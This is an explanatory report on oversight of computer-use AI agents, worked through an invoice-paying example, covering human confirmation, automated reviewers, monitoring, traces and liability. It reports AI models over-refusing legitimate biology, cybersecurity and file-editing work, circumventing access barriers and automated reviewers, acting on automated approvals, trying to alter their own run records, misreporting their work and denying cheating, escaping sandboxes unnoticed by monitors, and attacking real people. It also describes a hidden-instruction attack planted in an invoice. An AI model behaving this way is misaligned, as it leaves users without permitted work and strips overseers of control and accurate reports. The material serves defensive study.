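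OpenAI limits access to the riskiest abilities much more tightly. It initially reserved Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Such a limit works well for an ability that few customers need, but it wouldn't work for computer use, because spreading a scam involves the same clicking and typing as ordinary tasks like entering an invoice.

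Classifiers affect far more customers. Anthropic deliberately sets its misuse classifiers to block some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It made this "safety margin" wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index to the older Claude Opus 4.8, mostly on science questions. Another testing company, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. A business that processes invoices would seldom notice these handovers and refusals, but a biology laboratory might find the model almost useless for part of its work.

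Interruptions by safeguards can be worse on an API than in a finished product. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If its monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops. An agent that pays invoices could therefore stop partway through a batch, so its developer needs a way to resume without paying any invoice twice.

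Models can also be too suspicious without any outside classifier. The benchmark *1GC-7RC* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook the agent's own files for untrusted code and refused to change them, which stopped all progress. The researchers solved this by telling every agent that the files belonged to it and that it should ignore internal reminders suggesting otherwise. A malicious developer could say the same about stolen files, and the model could not easily tell that the claim was false.

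None of these controls stops a criminal who can do the same job with an open-weight model. The phone study suggests that such models are already good enough for many scams and harassment campaigns. If so, stricter rules at OpenAI and Google would lead their models to refuse more legitimate requests from honest users without stopping organised fraudsters.

The case for accepting false alarms is stronger for advanced hacking, at least until open-weight models catch up. OpenAI reports that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Small open-weight phone agents are no substitute for that. Restricting such a model can give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable one.

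The apps and banks that agents use have to do much of the work of preventing fraud that people can already commit with free models. They can limit new accounts, look for the same message sent to thousands of people, and delay payments to unfamiliar recipients. Agents are harder to detect in phone apps than on websites in one respect, because a phone agent taps the screen through the app itself. Sun and colleagues point out that this leaves none of the browser signals that websites commonly use to detect automation.

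## When a person must approve an action

A *confirmation* is a pause in which a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. For example, a developer can require confirmation of a payment to an unfamiliar recipient before the payment leaves the accounting software, which is earlier than a bank could hold it. A confirmation prevents harm only if the agent pauses at the right moment and the person notices what is wrong.

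### Four ways to keep a person involved

| | When the person acts | Example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Before the task starts | The bookkeeper writes that the agent may sign in to the accounting software |
| Confirmation | Just before a particular action | The bookkeeper approves 4,200 euros to the furniture supplier |
| Live supervision | While the agent works | The bookkeeper watches the screen and can stop the agent |
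| Hand-off | When the agent reaches a step it must not take | The bookkeeper types the new password |

Prior consent takes the least effort, but the bookkeeper gives it before anyone has looked at the invoices. When the agent asks for confirmation later, it can show the specific amount and account number.

Live supervision doesn't depend on the agent recognising a risky step, but it requires a person to watch the agent work. Operator's watch mode enforced supervision on sensitive sites by pausing the agent whenever the user left. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the later product of the same name also requires supervision on certain sites. Such a mode can check that the user is at the page, but not that they are paying attention.

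### OpenAI's three levels of approval

OpenAI gives developers a list of risky actions, sorted by the kind of approval each one needs:

| Level | Actions |
|---|---|
| The user must take over | The final step of changing a password; getting past a safety barrier, such as a browser's warning about an insecure connection |
| The agent asks immediately before acting | Confirming a financial transaction; sending or posting anything on the user's behalf; deleting data; changing permissions or API keys; running newly downloaded software; solving a CAPTCHA; changing security settings; taking medical-care actions |
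| Approval in the original request can be enough | Signing in to a site the user asked to visit; uploading, moving or renaming files; accepting a site's "are you sure?" warning; sending sensitive data for a use the user has specifically approved |

If the approval needed for the third level is missing or unclear, the agent should ask the user, who is the only one who can give it. An email containing the line "your manager has already approved this" does not count as approval, and neither does the model's own request to act.

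Suppose the bookkeeper tells the agent, "Sign in to the accounting software and process the new invoices." This instruction covers the login but not the payments, because a financial transaction needs approval when the agent is about to make it. The agent must also ask before it emails a supplier about a missing order number or deletes a duplicate draft. If a supplier's website sets off a security warning, the bookkeeper must decide whether to continue and must click through the warning personally. The agent can read the bills and find the purchase orders without approval.

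OpenAI advises that the agent finish all the safe work before asking for approval, and then explain the action, its risk and how it will carry it out. The bookkeeper can then judge a payment that the agent has already compared with the order. If the agent's account can enter payments but not release them, the bookkeeper's release of the payment can serve as the approval.

The harness has to enforce these levels, because models don't always stop at a barrier. OpenAI tested this with mostly low-stakes obstacles, such as "access denied" errors. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%.

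### Why typing already counts as sending

Most confirmations can wait until the agent is about to press a button such as "Submit". But OpenAI treats typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it, so the agent must ask before it types the data.

A web page can run code every time someone presses a key, and that code can immediately send the contents of a field to the site's server. Search boxes do this to suggest results, and some forms do it to save drafts. If a fraudulent "supplier portal" asks for the company's bank login, the fraudster may have the password before the agent reaches the submit button, so asking a person to confirm at that point would be too late.

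Opening a link can also share private data. If the address contains a customer's tax number, the site receives that number when the agent opens the link. OpenAI therefore requires approval before the agent opens such a link, unless the user has already agreed to that specific use. The request for approval should state what data the agent will share, who will receive it and why.

The rule applies to data sent to a third party. Typing an amount into accounting software on the company's own machine sends nothing outside, so the agent can fill in the form and ask before saving it. A web-based accounting service is a third party, so the bookkeeper would have to give approval in the opening instruction for the agent to enter the suppliers' bank details.

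### How often an agent asks

In January 2025, OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. A single task may contain several such actions:

```
P(at least one of five goes unasked) = 1 - 0.92^5 = 0.34
```

If misses were independent, an agent given a task with five risky actions would have about a 34% chance of taking at least one without asking. Misses probably cluster, because a model that fails to recognise one site's order button as a purchase will fail there every time. In the extreme case, where the agent asks about either all five actions or none, the chance is 8%.

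OpenAI credited confirmations with removing about 90% of the risk from Operator's mistakes, which is close to the most they could achieve at 92% recall if the risk is spread evenly over the actions:

```
risk removed = share of risky actions asked about × share of mistakes the user catches

0.92 × 1.0 = 0.92
0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46
```

The 90% figure therefore seems to depend on users catching nearly every mistake the agent shows them. If they caught half, the same agent would remove only about 46% of the risk.

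More recent tests measure harmful outcomes rather than missed questions, so their results don't directly update the 92% figure. In OpenAI's workplace test of September 2026, giving the model a written confirmation policy cut harmful outcomes by more than half for all three GPT-5.6 models. For the smallest, GPT-5.6 Luna, they fell from 19.7% to 7.2%. For GPT-6 Astra, they fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra is trained to be careful without the policy, and its remaining failures may be mostly cases where it fails to identify an action as risky, which an instruction to ask about risky actions can't do much to prevent.

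A helper function that holds every payment for the bookkeeper doesn't depend on the model recognising the risk.

### Several actions under one approval

If the agent returns a batch of actions that fills in the payment form and clicks "Save", the harness needs to hold only the click for approval. If the bookkeeper declines, the harness has to report to the model which actions ran and which didn't, or the model may continue as if the payment had gone through. Developers can avoid tracking partly completed batches by using a setting in Anthropic's API that limits Claude to one action per turn, though tasks then take more rounds.

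The bookkeeper can also approve several risky actions together. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Computer use* allows this if the actions are imminent and well defined, but not if later steps are still unclear. For example, the bookkeeper could approve a list of twelve payments that gives the supplier, account and amount for each, but that approval could not also cover any other payments that come in that day.

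Asking a person to approve twelve payments in one list interrupts them once instead of twelve times, but they are more likely to miss a wrong account number in the ninth row than in a separate request. The harness can reduce this risk by putting unusual payments at the top, such as those to a new supplier or a recently changed account.

### Code the user cannot judge

With GPT-6 Astra, the action a person must approve is often a script. A bookkeeper who can't read Python can only guess whether to approve it, and even people who can read code find ways to avoid being asked. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff who used Codex had told it to run any command beginning with "python" without asking. Since Python can do almost anything on a computer, that rule removes most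 of the protection that approval provides.

The payment helper still works in both cases, because it asks about each payment and not about the code.

### When nobody is there

If an agent needs approval overnight, when nobody is available to give it, it can wait, give up or proceed without it. Anthropic advises users of Claude Cowork not to schedule tasks that send messages, make purchases or do other things that are hard to undo. The invoice agent can follow this advice and still work overnight if it prepares payments for a person to approve in the morning, since a supplier's bill can nearly always wait until then.

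An agent may also act on automated messages as if a person had approved. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking challenges where the agent could attack targets outside its task. OpenAI reports that Astra tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions in 81% of cases. In 27% of cases, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of these its reasoning showed that it knew they were automated. The challenges were unusually difficult and Astra often suspected a simulation, so the rates don't carry over to office work. A developer can rule out this failure by having the harness accept approval only when a signed-in person presses a button, never from text in the conversation.

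### When a misled agent writes the question

Suppose the white sentence in the furniture bill has caused the agent to use the fraudster's account number. The bookkeeper then sees the question "Shall I pay the furniture supplier 4,200 euros for order 7741?" The supplier, amount and order are all correct, but the question omits the account number because the agent has no reason to flag a number it has accepted as correct. The bookkeeper approves, and the money goes to the fraudster.

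The harness should therefore write the approval question itself, using the values it is about to submit. It can show the account number next to the one in the supplier records and highlight any difference. If the agent works by clicking, the harness may have only click coordinates, but it can show a screenshot of the completed form.

Similarly, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from the software that reviews Claude Code's actions. A message such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" might lead the software to a wrong decision, and the same kind of message can persuade a bookkeeper who is asked to approve an action.

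### Approval fatigue

People who approve many harmless actions may stop reading the requests, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of requests. Most of those requests may be safe to approve, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Measuring fatigue would require knowing how often users approve harmful requests, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

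Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

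The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes more cautiously from the same data that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). These interruptions help steer the work, but they don't show that users would spot a dangerous action in time.

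People also seem to oversee agents less as tasks get harder. On Anthropic's API, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude itself classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

Anthropic argues from its findings that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its evidence on experienced users comes from programming, where people can test the result and often undo it. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift away from approvals may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

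The data support requiring approval for fewer actions. Only 0.8% of the actions on Anthropic's API appeared to be irreversible, so an agent that asked about those alone would interrupt its user eight times in a thousand actions. The share would be higher for an agent that makes payments, but most of the invoice agent's actions are still reading and comparing.

### How automated reviewers work

OpenAI and Anthropic have both built reviewers that answer most approval requests in place of the user. With OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex agent acts freely inside its sandbox. When it asks to act outside, a second agent considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely consequences. If the second agent refuses, it gives a reason so that the first can look for a safer method.

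Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved by Auto-review | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Without the reviewer, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three.

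Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, lets Claude Code read files and edit the current project without review. Other actions go through up to two stages of checks. The first is a fast filter that gives only a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic found that the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. However, in a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had wanted, the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude stops and asks the user. If no user is available, the program ends.

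| | Auto-review | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 0.4% of 10,000 actions |
| Overeager actions missed | 9.7% of artificial cases | 17% of 52 real cases |
| Attacks or data theft missed | 0.7% of artificial prompt injections | 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out |

The tests differ too much to show which reviewer is better. The 17% figure comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The reviewers ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are now old models, and Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models review better.

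A refusal works only if the agent accepts it. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around Auto-review in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around it.

### Do reviewers replace human judgement?

The case for automated reviewers is that they don't get tired and that they leave people with few enough requests to read properly. In the Codex example, someone with three questions to answer can think about each one.

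The objection is that the user never sees the actions that the reviewer wrongly approves. If an agent attempted 100 dangerous actions, a reviewer like Anthropic's would let about 17 through. A careful person might let five through, while someone who approved 93% of requests without reading them would let through about 93. Whether the reviewer is an improvement therefore depends on the person it replaces. Anthropic accepts this and recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise turn approvals off. It calls the mode "arguably a regression" for those who check every action carefully, and advises against substituting it for careful review where the stakes are high.

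Asking the user directly to approve an action removes the need to infer their consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" a set of code changes, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Another weakness affects payments. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the documents the agent has read. This protects it from hidden instructions, but it also means the reviewer can't trace where a value came from. If the bookkeeper asked only for "the new invoices", the reviewer can't check whether an account number came from the supplier records or from a fraudster's PDF. OpenAI's reviewer never receives actions taken inside the sandbox. Trębacz and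 colleagues also report that testers misled this reviewer into approving some commands, and they don't expect reviewers of this kind ever to give firm guarantees.

Developers can decide in advance which actions always need a person's approval, instead of requiring it for every action or for none. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, asks before permanently deleting files even when the user has switched off every other approval. The invoice agent could leave web searches and file access to an automated reviewer but send every payment to the bookkeeper, listing those with changed account numbers first.

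The company would still need to know whether the bookkeeper reads that list. It could find out by occasionally adding a test payment with a wrong account number. The harness would never submit this payment, even if the bookkeeper approved it. If the bookkeeper approved three out of ten test payments, the company would have an estimate of how often such errors get missed, and a reason to shorten the list.

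## Monitoring: who can see what the agent did

*Monitoring* means examining an agent's actions and their results while the agent is in use. A company can use test payments to check whether its bookkeeper reads the approval list, but it needs monitoring to learn what happens after an approval, such as whether the accounting software records the payment once or twice.

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues distinguish monitoring from auditing a model before release and from investigating an incident afterwards. Monitoring also differs from confirmation, because the action usually goes ahead while the monitor checks it. The two overlap in automated reviewers, which examine an action and can block it.

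### Four views of one payment

Suppose the invoice agent downloads the furniture bill from the supplier's website, fills in the payment form and clicks "Save". The screen freezes, so the agent clicks again. The accounting software records two payments of 4,200 euros, but the screen shows only the latest one. The agent tells the bookkeeper that it has paid the supplier.

| | What they can see | What they miss |
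|---|---|---|
| Provider | The task, the screenshots, both requests to click and the model's full reasoning | The second payment, which never appeared in a screenshot |
| Developer | The harness's records and the accounting software, with both payments | Often the model's full reasoning |
| User | A message that the agent has paid the supplier | The second click, and the second payment unless they open the payment list |
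| Operator of the supplier's website | A visitor who downloaded a bill | Whether the visitor was a person or an agent, and what happened next |

The developer can find the second payment only by looking in the accounting software, because the harness's records show two clicks, which could also be a harmless retry. The bookkeeper has read that the job is done and has little reason to check, so the supplier may be the first to notice, when 8,400 euros arrives.

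The provider is best placed to find out why a model took a particular action, such as clicking twice, because it can read all of the model's reasoning, which outsiders often can't. When Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, evaluated GPT-6 Astra, it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A provider can also compare activity across customers. If the same hidden sentence turns up in the invoices of forty companies, the provider might notice a pattern that no single developer would. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it began automatically monitoring all work in which outside customers' agents use tools with that model. The monitor receives the model's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI calls this an extra layer of protection and relies mainly on the model's training. Its own tests have found gaps in the monitoring.

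### One job, several accounts

A harmful job can go unnoticed in all four views if none of them shows enough of it. A fraudster might research furniture suppliers through an account with one provider, use another provider's model to format fake invoices, and send them with an ordinary mail program. The first provider sees questions about the furniture trade, and the second sees a request for an invoice template. Each victim sees a single invoice, and the fraudster's bank sees payments from companies that believe they owe the money.

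Each party's record may be complete and still look harmless, so keeping more records doesn't solve the problem. Someone would have to combine the different parties' records. A provider can look for links between its own accounts, but it can't search a competitor's, and an open-weight model run on a private computer leaves no record with any provider. Providers could share more data with one another, but most of it would concern customers who have done nothing wrong.

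Legitimate work can be split in the same way. If a developer uses one company's model to read invoices and another's to operate the accounting software, neither provider sees the whole run, so the developer has to keep a record that covers both.

### What a useful trace contains

After an incident, an investigator should be able to reconstruct the run from its trace. If the agent uses a helper function to enter payments, the trace might contain an entry like this:

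```
run        417, started by bookkeeper 3 at 08:00
versions   model, instructions and harness in use
action     enter_payment(supplier=118, invoice=5530, amount=4200)
values     amount from purchase order; account from supplier records
approval   bookkeeper 3 at 08:02:09
result     payment 90412 saved at 08:02:14
```

The "values" line matters most in fraud cases. If it showed that the account number came from an emailed PDF, the investigator would know where to look. The versions help with mistakes. Without them, a developer who changes the model and the instructions in the same week can't tell which change caused a new error. When the agent works by clicking, the trace also needs screenshots from before and after each important click, because coordinates alone reveal almost nothing.

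OpenAI's Agents SDK produces part of such a trace automatically. It records the model's outputs, its tool calls, handoffs between agents and the results of the developer's checks, and the developer can view the run step by step. OpenAI designed the SDK to work with other providers' models too, so a run that uses two companies' models can still have one trace. But OpenAI presents tracing mainly as a way to debug and improve agents. The trace will include where an account number came from or who approved a payment only if the developer adds that information.

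The agent shouldn't be able to change its own trace. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter the records of their runs. The outside evaluator METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in falsifying their reasoning. A developer can guard against tampering by having the harness send each trace entry to a separate machine that the agent's account can't reach.

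### Checking the outcome

If the accounting software froze before returning a result, even a careful trace might not show that it had saved two payments. An *outcome check* looks up the final state in the software itself:

```
payments for invoice 5530      expected 1      found 2
total paid to supplier 118     expected 4200   found 8400
changed supplier records       expected 0      found 0
```

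The last line looks for side effects, such as an overwritten address. The check should be ordinary code with its own read-only account, so that the agent's misreadings don't affect it. It should also run before the money leaves. If the bank collects payments at 6 p.m., a check at 5 p.m. can still stop the second payment, but a check the next morning can only lead to a refund request.

An agent's own report of its work is a poor substitute for monitoring. OpenAI tested its models on coding tasks chosen because they tend to bring out false claims, such as that the model had finished or verified something. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without the standing instructions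 that discourage such deception in its own products. Developers using the API have to write similar instructions themselves or do without them.

Asking the agent afterwards doesn't reliably show what it did either. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI also quotes two answers from GPT-5.6 Sol about its own behaviour, one calling it acceptable and the other unacceptable. A company that relied on such answers might get a different account of the same payment each time it asked.

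### Screenshots, bystanders and retention

An agent's records contain much information unrelated to its task. A screenshot of a company mailbox might show a colleague's sick note or a job applicant's address, though neither person chose to use the agent. An invoice agent that looks at 100 screens each morning produces about 25,000 screenshots in a working year. If the provider keeps each one for 30 days, it holds about 2,100 at any time.

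OpenAI doesn't train its models on business customers' data by default, even when it stores that data. That policy doesn't limit how long OpenAI keeps the data, and a stored screenshot can still leak in a security breach or become evidence in a lawsuit.

In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms let it keep API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers could get *zero data retention*, meaning the provider doesn't keep the content of requests after processing them. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5.2, so a hospital or law firm that needs zero retention would have to get an exception or choose another model.

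Under zero retention, a provider can still run classifiers on each request as it arrives, but it can't search past requests. Suppose a fraud is discovered in March, and investigators learn the exact sentence that the fraudster hid in the invoices. A provider that had kept February's requests could search them for that sentence to find other victims. Without those records, it could only watch for new cases, and any evidence from February would have to come from the developers' own traces.

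Developers can reduce this conflict by keeping text longer than images. The entry for the furniture payment is a few lines long and contains little about bystanders, so the company could keep it as long as its other accounting records. It could delete screenshots after a few weeks, except those of the payment form. The harness can also capture only the accounting window instead of the whole desktop, which keeps the sick note out of both the company's records and the provider's.

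### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write a *chain of thought*, text in which they work through a problem before they act. If the invoice agent wrote that it was using a new account number because of an instruction in the PDF, a monitor would learn both that the payment was false and why the agent made it. But *Monitoring Monitorability* cautions that this text doesn't represent everything a model computes, so it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

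OpenAI tested how much a monitor can learn from GPT-6 Astra. A second model acted as the monitor and answered questions about what Astra had done, and OpenAI compared the answers with the known facts. It varied what the monitor received:

| What the monitor received | Result for GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Worse at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and final answers only | Better |
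| Everything | Generally worse |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short and sometimes almost empty, and in several tests the difference largely disappeared when it wrote more. But in a test of destructive actions, Astra's reasoning was still less informative even when it was longer.

The improvement for actions is smaller than it looks. In some tests, Astra's final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. But in one test, which required the models to leak confidential figures secretly, Astra scored better because it hid the figures less skilfully. In two others, the difference came mostly from the monitor misjudging GPT-5.6 Sol.

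OpenAI also measured whether models can control the form and content of their reasoning by giving them instructions such as alternating between capital and small letters. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra did so 60.9% of the time. A model with this much control could, in principle, leave out what a monitor is looking for. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text, so a task that needs long reasoning should still leave evidence.

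Fewer tasks now require models to write out their reasoning, though. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as 凤凰网科技 reports, whereas earlier models managed at most about six minutes' worth. OpenAI warns that if later models decline as much as Astra did, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it won't accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is well aligned.

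An agent's written reasoning can also be easy to read but wrong. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test by tampering with software they used or maintained. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in replications the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. A monitor that accepted this reasoning would have treated a real attack as an exercise. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

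For most payments, the developer doesn't need the model's reasoning, because a wrong account number is visible in the action and in the accounting software, whatever the model wrote beforehand. The reasoning is more useful for working out whether the agent misread a digit or obeyed a planted instruction.

### When actions are all a monitor has

AISI tested a monitor that examined only actions. Models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the runs in which it made an attempt, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures leave out refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs:

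```
share of runs with an attempt    = 1 - 0.64    = 0.36
undetected escapes, all runs     = 0.36 × 0.45 = 0.16
```

AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the rate doesn't apply to the product customers use. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This is one reason AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

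### Models that suspect a test

Monitoring during real use matters more if models behave differently in tests. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that telling Astra about a monitor could make it write much less.

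The 96% figure counts runs in which the model considered that it might be being tested, whether or not this changed what it did. Anthropic also uses a narrower measure, based on the model's internal activity, which counts a transcript only if awareness of a test appears to have shaped a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how large the effect on behaviour is, or whether it makes the model look safer or less safe.

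OpenAI researchers compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results considerably, and giving it a false purpose made them worse.

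This suggests that a model's behavior depends more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it suspects it is being tested. An agent that mistakes a warning message for part of a puzzle may try to get around it, even though it would have obeyed the same warning in an office. Tests can therefore make an agent look better or worse behaved than it is in real use. A developer learns more about an invoice agent from its first few hundred real payments than from tests, if someone checks those payments.

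### Agent identifiers and incident reports

Website operators have the least information about what an agent did. In October 2026, AI agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff, in three separate events. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* connects the events to an outside alignment evaluation involving the testing firm Trajectory Labs, and reports that the agents accessed no private data. A safety test can therefore look like an attack to the operator of a website it reaches.

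In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed three remedies: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An *agent identifier* is a label that shows others they are dealing with an AI agent and can include details such as who runs it. With an identifier, the furniture supplier would know that its visitor was a customer's agent and whom to call about the extra 4,200 euros. If the agent misbehaved, the supplier could block it without blocking every automated visitor.

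A label is of little use if anyone can copy it, so in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues discuss tying an agent's identity to a person or company that others can hold to account. They also propose ways to undo an agent's actions and systems for reporting incidents. Incident reports could help when a fraudster splits a job among several accounts. A supplier whose letterhead the fraudster copied, a company that paid and a provider that noticed odd requests could each file a report, and whoever collected the reports could see that they described the same fraud.

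Criminals will leave identifiers off their agents. Websites could treat agents without an identifier more strictly, but they would first have to recognise them as agents. Honest developers may also drop identifiers if websites use them to block all agents. A permanent identifier would also let websites track what a company or person uses an agent for. Using a new identifier for each task would reduce this tracking if the organisation that issues the identifiers kept the owner's name and revealed it only after an incident, but that organisation would then hold a sensitive list of owners.

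### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Most didn't tell users or third parties by default that they were AI. Many also ignore robots.txt, a file listing the pages of a website that automated visitors may read, and some are built to get past systems that block bots, according to heise online's *AI agents*.

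The Index looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, including how its developer tests and monitors it.

| What the Index looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| All information | Nothing public for 227 of 1,350 items (17%) |
| Safety information | Nothing public for 135 of 240 items (56%) |
| Safety evaluations of the agent itself | Published for 4 of 30 agents |

Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose providers publish long safety reports, but those reports don't fully cover the finished agents. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer points out that behaviour critical to safety also comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. A report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, can't show whether a particular harness lets the agent click "Save" twice.

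The Index relies on public information and companies' replies, so a blank may mean a company tests its agent but doesn't publish the results. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index also leaves out agents built for a single specialised job, such as the invoice agent, so a company that wanted to know how well that agent is monitored would have to ask the developer for a sample trace and the results of recent outcome checks.

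## Who answers for what the agent does

A trace can show why the invoice agent paid the wrong account, but somebody still has to bear the loss. The party that *caused* the harm, the one that could have *prevented* it and the one that is *liable* for it (legally required to pay compensation) may all be different. Here, the fraudster who hid a sentence in a furniture bill caused the loss. The developer could have prevented it by having the agent take account numbers only from the supplier records. The company using the agent has lost the money and normally still owes the real supplier 4,200 euros. It bears the loss unless it has a claim against someone else.

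A company can't sue an AI agent, which isn't a legal person and owns nothing. It also usually can't escape its own obligations by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the wrong advice about fares that its website chatbot gave a passenger.

### Three wrong payments

Suppose an outside developer built the invoice agent and sold it to the company. The last column of this table gives a view of what would be fair, but a court might decide differently.

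| What happened | What caused the loss | Who could most easily have prevented it | Who should bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model read 4,200 as 42,000 | A model error | The developer, by comparing the amount with the purchase order | The developer |
| The agent obeyed a hidden sentence and paid a fraudster | The fraudster's attack | The developer, by looking up the account number in the supplier records | The fraudster, or the developer if nobody can find the fraudster |
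| The agent paid the wrong supplier after the developer removed confirmation | A model error that nobody had a chance to catch | The developer, by keeping the confirmation | The developer, unless the company asked for the change and understood the risk |

The developer bears much of the responsibility because a simple check in the harness would have stopped each of these payments. But the provider should share the loss if it told developers that its injection classifiers were running when a fault had switched them off. The company should bear at least part of the loss if the bookkeeper approved a payment even though the screen clearly highlighted a changed account number.

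Whether it was careless to remove the confirmation depends on what the confirmation cost and what it prevented. A well-known American test, from the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*, treats a party as careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the agent makes 5,000 payments a year, checking one takes 30 seconds of a bookkeeper's time at 30 euros an hour, and one payment in 1,000 goes wrong, at an average loss of 2,000 euros. The bookkeeper catches half of the errors:

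```
cost of checking every payment = 5,000 × 30 seconds × 30 euros/hour = 1,250 euros
expected loss prevented        = 5,000 × 1/1,000 × 2,000 × 1/2      = 5,000 euros
```

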